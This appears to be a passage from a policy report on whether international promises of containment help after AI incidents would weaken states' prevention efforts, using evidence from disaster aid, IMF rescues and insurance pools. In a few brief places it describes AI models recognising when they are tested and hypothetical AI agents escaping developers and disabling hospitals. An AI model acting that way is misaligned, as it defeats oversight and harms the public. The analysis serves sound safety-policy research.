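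Cohen and Werker (2004), in *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration*, built this problem into a model of a government's budget. Aid workers in East Africa had told them that relief sometimes encouraged officials to do the wrong thing. In the model, a drought or storm arrives with a fixed probability, and prevention only reduces the harm it does. Aid agencies send relief until the next dollar would do more good in another country. Relief therefore raises victims to about the same standard of living whether the government prepared a little or not at all, so preparation that would still leave them below that standard gains them nothing. Cohen and Werker call the resulting neglect the bailout effect.

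The effect can be abrupt, as an invented example shows. Suppose a cyclone has a 10% chance of striking each year and would do $1,000 million of damage to an unprepared country, and that every $35 million spent each year on shelters and warnings halves the damage. Without aid, the government does best by spending $35 million, for a total expected cost of about $85 million a year. If donors cover any damage above $900 million, spending nothing would cost the government an average of $90 million a year, so it still pays for the shelters and warnings. If donors cover any damage above $800 million, spending nothing costs only $80 million a year, and the government stops spending altogether.

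In the earlier budget model, a promise of $15 billion reduced prevention by less than 1%. The results differ because the models assume different kinds of help. In Cohen and Werker's model, relief grows as preparation shrinks, so it replaces what the government would have done. If donors sent a fixed $200 million after every cyclone, the government would still spend its $35 million, because each dollar on shelters would save as much as before. Much AI prevention makes an incident less likely instead of less harmful, and then even a fixed payment weakens the incentive. But circuit breakers and shutdown systems limit the harm from an incident, as cyclone shelters do, and a promise that foreign teams will stay until an incident is over resembles the open-ended relief in Cohen and Werker's model.

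Aid can also make a country safer, for example by paying for the roads and telephones that officials need in an evacuation. Raschky and Schwindt write the chance of surviving a disaster as

q = τY + αT

where Y is income per person, τ is the tax rate that pays for protection, T is past aid per person and α is the share of aid that adds to protection. More aid raises q directly through αT. It may also lead the government to cut τ, either because aid already provides some protection or because the government expects relief later. Only the data can show which effect is larger.

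### Death tolls as a measure of prevention

Raschky and Schwindt had no direct measure of prevention, so they inferred it from deaths. If two storms of equal strength hit similar countries and more people die in the country that had received more aid, weaker precautions are one possible reason. They studied about 290 storms, 1,100 floods and 365 earthquakes between 1980 and 2002. They controlled for wind speed, rainfall or earthquake magnitude, and for income, population, trade and each country's general exposure to the hazard. They also lacked a complete record of disaster relief, so they used the total development aid a government had received the year before as a measure of the help it might expect.

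The table converts their coefficients into the change in deaths when past aid doubles. The conversion is approximate because some countries had negative net aid, which has no logarithm unless rescaled.

| Disaster | Change in deaths if past aid doubles | 95% range | Same estimate, using instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | +73% | +8% to +178% | +141% |
| Floods | +7% | −24% to +50% | +33% |
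| Earthquakes | −49% | −82% to +43% | +143% |

Only the storm results differ clearly from zero. The flood and earthquake results are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

The last column tries to correct for the possibility that badly run countries both attract aid and lose many people in storms, which would make aid look deadly when it was not. Raschky and Schwindt used three instruments, which are factors that should change how much aid a country receives but have no other effect on storm deaths: how closely the country voted with the United States at the United Nations, its oil reserves and its gas production. They then relied only on the part of aid that these predict. The method worked best for storms, where the instruments accounted for about 42% of the variation in aid that the other variables left unexplained. For earthquakes the figure was 6%, so the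 143% means very little. Oil is also a questionable instrument, because oil revenue can change how a government treats its citizens even if no donor is involved.

The difference between storms and earthquakes may come from the cost of prevention. International agencies often supply storm forecasts, and a government can save many lives cheaply by passing them on. Earthquake-resistant housing is too expensive for most people in poor countries, so a government that never paid for it has little spending to cut. If this is right, expected help mainly weakens cheap precautions that depend on officials doing their jobs.

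The storm result held when Raschky and Schwindt controlled for corruption, the rule of law and democracy. It disappeared when they controlled for colonial history, and when they examined aid from France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States separately. In an analysis of yearly totals, more aid was associated with a higher chance of any flood deaths but fewer flood deaths overall. They warn that some of those estimates are unreliable.

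Raschky and Schwindt reached a firmer conclusion in a later study, *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma* (2016), which examined 5,089 major disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They concluded that past aid reduced recipients' incentive to protect people, which made disasters both more likely and more harmful. Aid can affect the number of disasters because whether an earthquake becomes a major disaster depends partly on the buildings. The effect appeared stronger in poorer countries with weaker political institutions. The later study also improved on the earlier one by covering only developing countries, since about a third of the storms in the earlier sample struck rich countries such as the United States, Australia and Japan, which give aid and do not receive it.

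Aid also follows disasters, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Hurricane Mitch killed about 5,600 people in Honduras in 1998, and yearly development aid rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999 before settling at around $640 million. Countries that are often hit by storms will therefore tend to have both high past aid and many deaths. Adjusting for how often storms hit a country removes some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

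Death tolls depend on much more than prevention. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, found in data on 73 countries that richer countries had as many natural disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Raschky and Schwindt controlled for income and, in some versions of their analysis, institutions, but any remaining difference in how well countries are run could be mistaken for an effect of aid. Even if aid does raise death tolls, the reason might be that governments moved their own money elsewhere once donors were paying for roads and clinics, rather than that they expected rescue. Raschky and Schwindt accept that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their figures for past aid.

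### Countries that relief does not easily reach

If expected relief weakens prevention, countries that cannot count on it should prepare better. Cohen and Werker looked for evidence of this, which they describe as "preliminary empirics" in the published version of their paper, *The Political Economy of "Natural" Disasters* (2008). One of their comparisons concerns landlocked countries, because they reasoned that aid has more trouble reaching them. Werker presented this comparison in a lecture, *The Economics of "Natural" Disasters* (2013).

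| Group of countries | Disaster deaths per million people | People affected per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Landlocked | 8.5 | 22.1 |
| Not landlocked | 19.0 | 16.3 |

The death rates fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a landlocked country has no coast for a tsunami or storm surge to hit. In 1991 a single cyclone killed about 140,000 people in Bangladesh, most of them near the sea. The second column counts against the theory, since a better-prepared country should have fewer people affected, not more. Poor roads might explain part of this difference. Weak infrastructure can hinder evacuation and slow recovery in these countries, according to *Disaster risk reduction in landlocked developing countries*, a page from the UN's disaster agency, UNDRR. Drought may also matter, because it can affect millions of people while killing few of them directly. Simple averages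 cannot separate the effects of these causes from the effect of a government's expectations.

Cohen and Werker also compared pariah states, which had bad relations with likely donors, with their neighbours. Natural disasters killed 808 people in South Africa while it was under international sanctions over apartheid, from 1962 until early 1990, and 920 people from then until 2002, a period less than half as long. South Africa's yearly toll therefore more than doubled, while the yearly toll in Africa as a whole fell by more than 80%. But famines such as Ethiopia's dominate the African figure, and they have little to do with how South Africa prepared for floods. Cohen and Werker ran no formal tests because, they note, pariah governments have reason to hide deaths.

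The other example was Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, where the disaster database recorded one event, a burst water pipeline in 1995 that cost $42 million. Algeria had 43 disasters in the same period. Its death toll is 4,300 in the working paper but 58 in Werker's lecture, a large gap when the comparison rests on so few countries. Libya's record may also have been luck. Engineers found cracks in two dams above Derna in 1998, while Libya was still isolated, and successive governments failed to repair them. Both dams collapsed in a storm in September 2023, killing thousands.

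*Economic Sanctions and Government Spending Adjustments* (2021) reports that states under economic sanctions cut spending on disaster preparedness, which they treat as a low priority, and then suffer greater losses. This contradicts the idea that isolation makes governments careful. Sanctions reduce a government's income as well as its hope of rescue, so the finding does not prove that expecting help is harmless, but it does suggest that lack of money can affect preparedness more than lack of a rescuer.

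### How much help governments can expect

A government can only become careless about losses that it expects others to cover, and foreign aid covers little of the damage after most disasters. Becerra and colleagues found that the median rise in aid equalled 0.14% of the recipient's national output and less than 3% of the damage. They conclude that vulnerable countries should not expect large surges in aid and need other ways to pay for recovery. Countries with large reserves of foreign currency received smaller increases.

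A 2008 study by the economist Dean Yang, which Becerra and colleagues cite, gave a much higher estimate, with aid eventually covering 73% of hurricane damage in developing countries. The difference matters because, in the budget model, help worth 3% of the counted loss raises the chance of an incident by 3%, while help worth 73% makes it 3.7 times as likely. Another study they cite found no clear rise in aid after climatic disasters and only a small, delayed one after geological disasters. Aid can also far exceed the median. Honduras's extra aid in 1999 alone equalled about 35% of the $3.8 billion in losses from Hurricane Mitch, and a finance minister who had seen that might expect more than 3% after the next disaster.

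Governments of poorer countries sought aid after only 27% of the disasters that affected more than 1% of their population, and some refused it when donors offered. A government that is reluctant to ask for help after a disaster probably did not plan its prevention budget around receiving it. But governments may expect more aid than this figure suggests, since aid agencies already working in a country can send supplies without a formal request. Leaders may also save their requests for the worst disasters, which matter most for a comparison with AI.

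Expected help has not stopped poor governments from preparing either, which the political scientist Jennifer Bussell regards as a puzzle for theories of moral hazard. In *Shocks and Politics*, she describes arriving in Mozambique's flooded capital, where rubbish had blocked the drains, and learning that officials were already tracking the storm, planning evacuations and placing boats in inland areas. Neighbouring Zimbabwe, however, did less than Mozambique to prepare for drought. Pakistan's flood preparations were less organised than India's, and even Indian states facing the same cyclones prepared to different degrees.

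Bussell argues that leaders prepare when past disasters have hurt many people, when rivals could use the next one to remove them, and when they have officials who can carry out the plans. People who have lived through a badly handled disaster can judge whether the government did better the next time, so preparation can win support despite American evidence that voters overlook it. In the Indian state of Odisha, a cyclone in 1999 killed about 10,000 people, and one in 2013 killed fewer than 50 after officials evacuated about a million. India is an imperfect counterexample to moral hazard because its government largely stopped accepting disaster relief from foreign governments after the 2004 tsunami. Mozambique is a better one because it has long depended on aid.

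The fear of losing power also appears in Cohen and Werker's account. Every government in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, fell after the 1970s drought, according to a disaster specialist they quote. In 1984 later governments there helped to found a network to prevent food crises, although the region still received food aid. In Ethiopia, by contrast, they argue that reliable food aid let the government put off solving the causes of hunger. But they note that it reformed farming after the 1984 famine and the fall of the military regime in 1991. Harvests grew, but storage and distribution lagged behind, and after a very good year in 2001 prices fell so low that farmers planted less. These serious mistakes look more like incomplete policy than confidence in a rescue.

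### Financial rescues and nuclear accidents

In the best-known test of moral hazard in IMF lending, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia, Isabel Schnabel and Jeromin Zettelmeyer compared interest rates on emerging-market bonds before and after Russia defaulted in 1998 without being rescued. Lenders afterwards charged more and distinguished more sharply between strong and weak economies, as they would if they had previously counted on bailouts. But a default can also teach lenders that a whole class of loans is riskier than they thought, and the study measured how lenders behaved, not governments. Axel Dreher and Roland Vaubel did study governments, in dozens of countries between 1975 and 1997, and found larger budget deficits and faster money growth where governments could still borrow more from the IMF. The main rebuttal is Mussa's argument that borrowers repay the IMF, so their own taxpayers bear most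 of the cost. Some governments also worked hard to avoid needing a second rescue. South Korea, which had borrowed from the IMF in 1997, raised its foreign-currency reserves from about $20 billion at the end of that year to more than $250 billion ten years later. That is hard to reconcile with a government relaxing because it expects to be rescued, though the harsh terms of the first rescue probably explain much of the increase.

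No state is known to have weakened its reactor safety rules because the 1986 assistance convention gave it access to foreign help. Most rules became stricter. Reactor operators founded a worldwide association in 1989 to review one another's plants, states agreed a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and Japan replaced its regulator after Fukushima. But Chernobyl had frightened governments just before they signed the assistance convention, and Western states were soon paying to make Soviet-built reactors safer, so a small loss of care could easily have been hidden. The assistance convention is also a weak test of moral hazard because it does not oblige anyone to send help. Where states have been lax, other causes explain it better. Japan had joined the assistance convention long before 2011, but a parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima blamed collusion between the government, the regulator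 and TEPCO. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to rewrite its rules, decide on licences within 18 months and reconsider its radiation limits, with the stated aim of building reactors faster.

### What carries over to rich states with AI companies

The estimates from poor countries should not be applied directly to the United States or China. The 73% rise in storm deaths comes from comparing countries with different levels of development aid, and neither state depends on aid. The effect also appeared strongest where institutions were weak. Becerra and colleagues also found that richer countries receive less help after disasters, and Cohen and Werker expect governments that badly need the money to be the most tempted.

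A closer comparison is the European Union's Solidarity Fund, which member states set up after floods in 2002 to help one another with major disasters. It normally pays 2.5% of the direct damage up to a threshold that depends on the size of the economy, and 6% of the damage above it. In the budget model, help on that scale would raise the chance of an incident by 3% to 6%. This estimate comes from a formula, not from measured effects on Europe's flood defences, but it shows how limited a promise between rich states can be.

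Wealth is less reassuring when the danger is new. Rich countries lose fewer people in earthquakes partly because they learned from earlier ones what to build. No country has been through a catastrophic AI incident, so voters cannot compare a government's precautions with what happened last time. By Bussell's reasoning, even capable governments then have a weak political motive to prepare. A promise of help would not cause that neglect, but the neglect would make the promise matter more, because governments that give little weight to their own possible losses change their precautions most when help is promised.

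The storm results may also apply to AI in a limited way. The precautions most at risk were probably cheap and routine, such as passing on a warning. The AI equivalents would be reading companies' incident reports promptly, checking that laboratories have fixed known weaknesses and keeping an emergency contact list up to date. A rich government can easily afford these and still neglect them. Australian officials were slow to notice OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach, although nobody there was counting on foreign help.

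The disaster studies cover precautions that governments provide, but companies carry out much of the prevention in AI. We can therefore learn little from cyclone shelters about how a developer will behave if it expects foreign teams to contain its mistakes. The IMF evidence is somewhat more relevant because it shows private lenders responding to rescues that governments had arranged with one another.

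The disaster evidence applies better to smaller states than to the superpowers. If a small country hosts data centres, has few specialists of its own and receives an open-ended promise that foreign teams will contain any escaped AI system, their help could cover a large share of its losses, as aid did in Honduras. Cohen and Werker's example shows how such a promise could remove the country's reason to prepare at all. Good institutions or a stated limit on the help would make that less likely.

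## What drives state spending on AI safety, and whether a change could be measured

A promise of help would be one of many influences on what a government spends on prevention. Recent budgets suggest that some of the others are strong enough to hide its effect.

### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI systems, informs British and allied policymakers, does its own research and gives more than £15 million in grants. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind and reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has a budget of about £66 million a year. On 24 October 2026 the finance ministry announced an additional £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

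The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and in June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit this spending, and a separate law would have to provide the money. In mid-November the government was still running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

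Other governments organise the work differently. The EU's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine those that break the rules. Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Japan runs its institute inside an existing agency, and China's AI Safety and Development Association links existing universities and laboratories, so a single budget line may show little of what either country spends.

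Even the British and American figures depend on what one counts. The October package also included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The increase is £120 million if only the institute counts as prevention, and £415 million if all of these items do. In the United States, the spending agreement for 2026 set aside at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. That is more than five times the sum usually quoted for the American centre.

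Public budgets also leave out most of what companies spend on testing and security, though some company money reaches public programmes. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to a research project run by the British institute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also to give Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. The companies set the price of those credits, so providing them may cost much less than their stated value.

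The larger omission from government budgets is what developers spend to comply with regulation. As an invented example, suppose a testing rule costs ten developers $50 million each a year and costs the government $5 million a year to enforce. Repealing the rule would cut annual spending on prevention by $505 million, but the government's own budget would fall by only $5 million.

### Competition between states

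A state that fears a rival may use an AI system before it is safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study this problem in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding when to use a risky technology. A simplified calculation with invented figures compares the incentive created by a race with that created by promised help.

Suppose a state could use a new system now, with a 2% chance of disaster, or test it for another year and cut the chance to 1%. If the state counts a disaster as a $500 billion loss, the extra year of testing saves an expected $5 billion. But during that year a rival might take a lead worth $40 billion. Waiting is the better choice only if the state thinks the chance of that is below 12.5%, because 12.5% of $40 billion is $5 billion.

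If other states promise $15 billion of help, the tests save 1% of $485 billion, or $4.85 billion, and the threshold falls to 12.1%. The promise changes the decision only if the state estimates its rival's chances at between 12.1% and 12.5%, and few governments could estimate them that precisely. Ministers who count only $50 billion of the loss would have a threshold of 1.25% without help and about 0.9% with it, so they would hurry at almost any sign of a rival, with or without the promise.

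A state far behind has less reason to hurry, since using a weaker system early brings the danger without the lead. This fits the finding by Stafford and colleagues that a lagging state often waits until it has caught up. The United States and China are close enough for the race to matter. Wilkinson and colleagues expected Chinese AI investment to reach $98 billion in 2025 and estimated private investment in the United States at $110 billion, about 11,000 times the American centre's budget. Most of that money pays for more capable systems, so the comparison gives an idea of how little public testing costs relative to the race.

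Regulators face what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Competition probably pushes governments towards waiting, because companies complain at once about an unnecessary rule, while a missing one may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

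The same assessment found that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, though 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves how much to slow down for safety. The assessment also found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested. A government with a constant budget may therefore get less safety for its money each year, even if no other state has promised to help it.

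### Free-riding, lobbying and public alarm

When one country works to prevent AI incidents, it protects other countries too, so each is tempted to leave the work to someone else. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask how far AI safety fits what economists call a public good, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. If British testers find that a model helps people build weapons, and its developer fixes the fault, users in countries that paid nothing for the test are safer too.

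Free-riding looks like moral hazard in a budget but has a different cause. A free-riding state spends less because other states are doing the prevention, whereas moral hazard leads a state to spend less because others will bear part of its losses. An assistance agreement could easily produce both, since its members would probably share test results as well as promise help. Canada might then cut its own testing because it could read Britain's results. If the Canadian tests had only repeated the British ones, nobody would be less safe, but a comparison of budgets would show a fall in prevention.

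Blomquist and colleagues also point to an exception in free-riding theory, which economists call a privileged group, meaning actors with enough resources and interest to provide a public good whatever others do. The United States ought to qualify, since it is home to most leading developers and has the most at stake. Yet its testing body gets about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP. American intelligence agencies may do some of the same work out of public view, so the public figures may understate US spending.

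Industry influence might explain part of this. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's shift away from safety and towards "competitiveness" to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the desire for growth. But companies do not always lobby for less oversight. AP reported that OpenAI urged policymakers to give the American body more money and support. A developer that already tests its models carefully may want a public tester that examines its rivals too.

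Legislative tactics can change the sums just as much. When the House committee met in June, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, and Roll Call quoted him saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. At the same time, the committee gave the centre more work, asking it to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, according to the House Science Committee's record.

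Public alarm pushes the other way, toward more spending. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the British increase to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Britain announced the increase two days later, so that scare probably came too late to influence it. The earlier breaches of Hugging Face and the Australian health portal had more time to affect the decision.

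Alarm has not yet had the same effect in Washington. The American centre still had a budget of $10 million a year in November, although several of the summer's incidents began with American companies. Voters may change that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined two issues, and someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no view on AI testing.

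### Whether anyone could detect a change

Suppose ten states receive a promise of help and ten similar states do not, and researchers compare how their prevention budgets change over the next year. All the figures in this example are invented. Budgets also change for other reasons, such as elections and incidents, and these changes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference between the two group averages, is

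30 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 13 percentage points

Researchers conventionally treat a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 26 points. They also usually want an 80% chance of passing that test if the effect exists, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 38 points. The table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger studies.

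| States in each group | Standard error (points) | Smallest effect found reliably (points) | Chance of detecting a 22% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 53 | 21% |
| 10 | 13 | 38 | 37% |
| 30 | 8 | 22 | 81% |

In the budget model, the short-sighted government cut spending by 22%. The ten-state study would miss a cut of that size more often than not. Detecting it reliably would take about 30 states in each group, but the international network of AI safety institutes had only ten members when it began in 2024. Detecting the far-sighted government's cut of 0.8% would take about 22,000 states in each group, far more than exist.

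A study this small can mislead even when it finds an effect. If the true fall were 22%, only estimates of 26% or more would be statistically significant, so every significant result would overstate the fall by about a fifth or more. Studies that found nothing would attract less attention, so readers could come to believe that moral hazard is stronger than it is.

Waiting for more data may not make a one-off 22% cut easier to detect. If budget changes are independent from year to year, they accumulate, and after three years their total would have a standard deviation of about 52 percentage points, while the cut would still be 22%. Waiting would help only if budgets tended to return to a stable trend.

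Real budgets may also vary by much more than 30%. If Congress provided the proposed $20 million, the American centre's funding would double, which alone would raise the average budget change in a ten-state group by 10 percentage points. The British increase is also hard to classify because £120 million would add about 45% to the institute's annual budget if spread over four years, but would nearly triple it if spent in one.

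The two groups would probably differ in other ways as well. Governments tend to sign agreements after a frightening event, as they did after Chernobyl, and the same event makes them spend more on prevention. Suppose alarm raised the signatories' budgets by 15% and the promise then cut them by 22%. The budgets would end up about 10% lower, and researchers who used the other ten states as a baseline would find less than half of the true effect. If alarm had raised the signatories' budgets by about 28%, it would have cancelled the cut.

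A budget also wouldn't reveal risk compensation, because a government might respond to the promise of help by letting its companies release systems sooner while spending as much as before.

### Better measures

Researchers could track rules instead of budgets. They would record each change to the rules on testing, incident reporting and model security, whether it made the rules stricter or weaker, and the reasons officials gave. If a state relaxed its testing rules after signing an agreement and cited foreign help as a reason, that would be good evidence that the promise had reduced its prevention. This method would also detect the repeal of a testing rule that barely changed the government's own spending.

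Officials rarely admit that they are relying on someone else, so the absence of such statements would be weak evidence that they aren't. They may also cite promised help as an excuse for a change they wanted anyway. The EU's shift illustrates the problem, because a government with that many reasons to relax its rules would not need to mention help. Comparing states that joined the agreement with states that stayed out would also be useful, but again there would be too few states.

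Budget debates could show whether legislators cite the promise of help when they argue about spending. Researchers could easily start now, because politicians' current reasons are on record. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for money to advance "responsible innovation" in AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies NIST research, including research on AI, on grounds of American competitiveness. The British announcement stresses threats to infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. If, after an agreement, legislators began to argue that foreign teams made part of a testing budget unnecessary, researchers could date the change.

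The debates might also show that the agreement increased spending. A state that had promised to send experts would need to employ some, and ministers might cite the agreement when asking for more money. Researchers could identify each argument in a transcript, but not in a budget total. The method works best where legislatures debate spending openly, so researchers would learn little about China from it. Even in democracies, the decisive conversations often take place inside a finance ministry, and researchers may have to wait years for the documents.

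Researchers could survey the same officials and outside experts before and after an agreement, asking what share of the losses from a described incident they expect other states to cover. The answers would give a rough estimate of H/S, the quantity on which the dispute depends. An increase from 2% to 4% after signing would suggest that the agreement had done little harm, while an increase from 5% to 50% would be alarming, particularly among officials who set budgets.

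An experiment within the survey could avoid the problem of having too few states. Suppose researchers gave 200 officials the same description of an AI danger, told a random half that foreign teams had promised to help, and asked everyone to propose a prevention budget. If the proposals had the same 30-point spread as before, the standard error would be about 4 points and the smallest reliably detectable effect about 12, so a 22% cut would be easy to detect. But proposing a budget on a questionnaire has no consequences for an official, and those who know what the researchers are looking for may avoid appearing careless. The experiment could show that people respond to promised help in principle, but not how much of that response would remain when a cabinet sets the actual budget.

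Researchers could also count the models that an institute tests before release, the days it takes to read a company's incident report and its vacant posts. The American centre has a $10 million allocation, but according to AP it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned after a few months. Such records would reveal a decline sooner than a budget would, but researchers would still have to find out why it happened.

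## Whether conditions on help reduce one problem and worsen the other

Negotiators would not have to wait for such measurements, because insurers already have standard ways of limiting moral hazard. Trout writes that they leave the policyholder with part of the loss, charge risky customers more, monitor them, refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards, and reject claims after gross negligence. If these efforts prevent more harm than the cover encourages, insurance makes an industry safer, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. He also notes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or led policyholders to comply only superficially and hide information.

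States could write similar conditions into an assistance agreement, but somebody would have to judge whether a state had met them. A customer can sue an insurer that wrongly rejects a claim, but a government with an out-of-control AI agent in its hospitals would have no comparable court to turn to. Whoever judged its case could use the decision to favour allies or extract concessions.

### Requiring preparation in advance

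The African Union set up African Risk Capacity in 2012 to help its members cope with droughts and other disasters. One arm helps governments plan, and the other sells them insurance. The insurance arm had paid more than $170 million in claims by 2024, according to African Risk Capacity (2024). The German development bank KfW (2023) singles the scheme out among regional insurance pools for how much preparation it requires.

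African Risk Capacity's *Criteria for Granting Certificates of Good Standing* (2016) require a government to hold a certificate before it can buy cover. To get one, it must sign the treaty, adapt the scheme's risk model to its own territory, keep up with its fees and submit a plan for spending any payout. A peer-review committee examines the plan, and a board approves all or part of it. The government must update the plan every two years and submit a more detailed final version before it receives money for a particular disaster. If it breaks the rules, the board can withdraw the certificate, and any payout due goes into an escrow account.

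These conditions govern how a state spends the money. No government can prevent a drought, and the conditions don't require anyone to dig wells or plant hardier crops. The scheme can therefore show whether conditions improve the response to a disaster, but not whether they make up for lost prevention.

The results are mixed. In *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024) examined payouts to 11 countries between 2020 and 2023. They found better coordination and response planning, although other agencies had also worked on these. The scheme aims to pay within 30 days, but the median drought payout arrived 116 days after the end of the season, or 68 days excluding cases where the model and the losses on the ground disagreed. Approving the final plans was one of the two main causes of delay, and Ward and colleagues suggest that the scheme consider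 dropping the final plan after cyclones. Only one of the five responses they studied closely was faster than ordinary relief in comparable crises. They also found no monitoring documents for most payouts, although the guidelines ask for monthly reports, so the conditions slowed the help without ensuring that anyone checked its use.

An AI agreement could require a similar response plan, stating who may order a data centre to shut down and who can give foreign experts access to a developer's logs. Outsiders can easily check such a plan, and it would speed up the help. But it would not make up for any drop in prevention. To do that, the agreement would have to require testing, inspection and security at the developers.

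Those conditions are much harder to judge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Inspectors could confirm that a state requires tests, but not that the tests would catch the danger, so a careless state could pass by meeting the formal requirements. Inspectors might also demand a developer's secrets before issuing a certificate.

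Conditions on help could also discourage early reporting. A government that had let its inspections lapse would know that reporting an incident might expose the lapse and disqualify it from help. The agreement could reduce that fear by requiring checks on fixed dates, with a certificate for states that pass, and guaranteeing containment help for any incident that begins while the certificate is valid.

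States may also seek help elsewhere to avoid conditions. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017) found that joining the scheme often took years and that the pool was shrinking. Several interviewees complained that donors were paying for contingency funds and rival products that undercut it. If Washington or Beijing offered its allies unconditional help, those allies would have little reason to accept inspections.

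### Leaving the source state with part of the cost

Insurance pools usually share costs by setting a threshold. Members of the African scheme choose how much drought risk to keep, according to African Risk Capacity (2015). The World Bank describes Jamaica's cover as layered, with the country's own budget, credit agreed in advance and regional insurance, and then a catastrophe bond for the rarest and worst storms. If such a storm comes, the government receives the bond investors' money.

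A damage threshold suits financial aid better than help with containment. If foreign teams could act only after a runaway agent had done $10 billion of damage, it would be much harder to stop by the time they arrived. They could instead start at once and send a bill afterwards.

In the budget model, billing the source state for help reduces H. Suppose a $10 billion operation saves that state $15 billion and averts $200 billion in losses worldwide. If the state pays the full cost, H falls to $5 billion. For the short-sighted government, which counts only $50 billion of its losses, the bill cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 2.9% to 2.2% and the expected worldwide loss from $22.9 billion to $17.8 billion, which is below the $20 billion expected with no promise. For the far-sighted government, which counts $500 billion, the bill cuts the expected worldwide loss only from $1.65 billion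 to $1.62 billion. These figures assume that ministers give the bill as much weight as the help.

A bill also gives a government a reason to wait and see whether it can fix the problem alone. For the far-sighted government, the benefit of the bill would be cancelled if waiting reduced the damage averted by more than about $16 billion out of the $200 billion. Billing is therefore a poor idea when the state is careful and a much better one when it is careless, but the helpers may not know which kind of state they are dealing with.

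Billing states for help makes it less profitable to exaggerate a danger, but helpers could then favour an ally by forgiving its debt while pursuing everyone else's. Poor countries might also be unable to pay. e-Pact found that the African scheme once regarded subsidised premiums as harmful to its long-term finances, but by 2017 saw them as necessary for its survival. Charges in proportion to national income would be fairer, though a small charge would give a state less reason to be careful.

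### Containment help without compensation

States could promise technical help but no money. Money always fails the test of H/S against R/L, and excluding it would also remove much of the reward for exaggeration.

But a government that expects blame and claims for damages would then have less to gain from asking for help early, because it would get technicians, who might learn its secrets, and no money to calm its voters. Victims would also have to rely on whatever their own governments could afford.

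Paying states that suffer from an incident but did not cause it would avoid part of this problem. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and shut down Kenyan hospitals, paying Kenya would not reduce America's own losses. The payment would weaken prevention in the United States only if it replaced damages that Americans would otherwise have paid. Kenya might spend a little less on protecting its hospitals, but it could not have prevented the escape.

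The European Union already separates the two kinds of help. The Solidarity Fund pays money, while the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* cites as an example of rapid coordination, organises shared teams and equipment. For AI the boundary would be less clear, because a year's free use of a powerful defensive model after an incident would be worth a great deal of money. An agreement would therefore need to say when containment ends.

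Refusing compensation also would not eliminate moral hazard in every case. Containment still reduces the developer's liability, and help that mostly protects the source state can do more harm than good.

### Paying on a measured hazard

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, a pool now called CCRIF, limits moral hazard in another way, by not basing payouts on the losses governments report. It began in 2007, after Hurricane Ivan had cost Grenada and the Cayman Islands nearly 200% of a year's output each.

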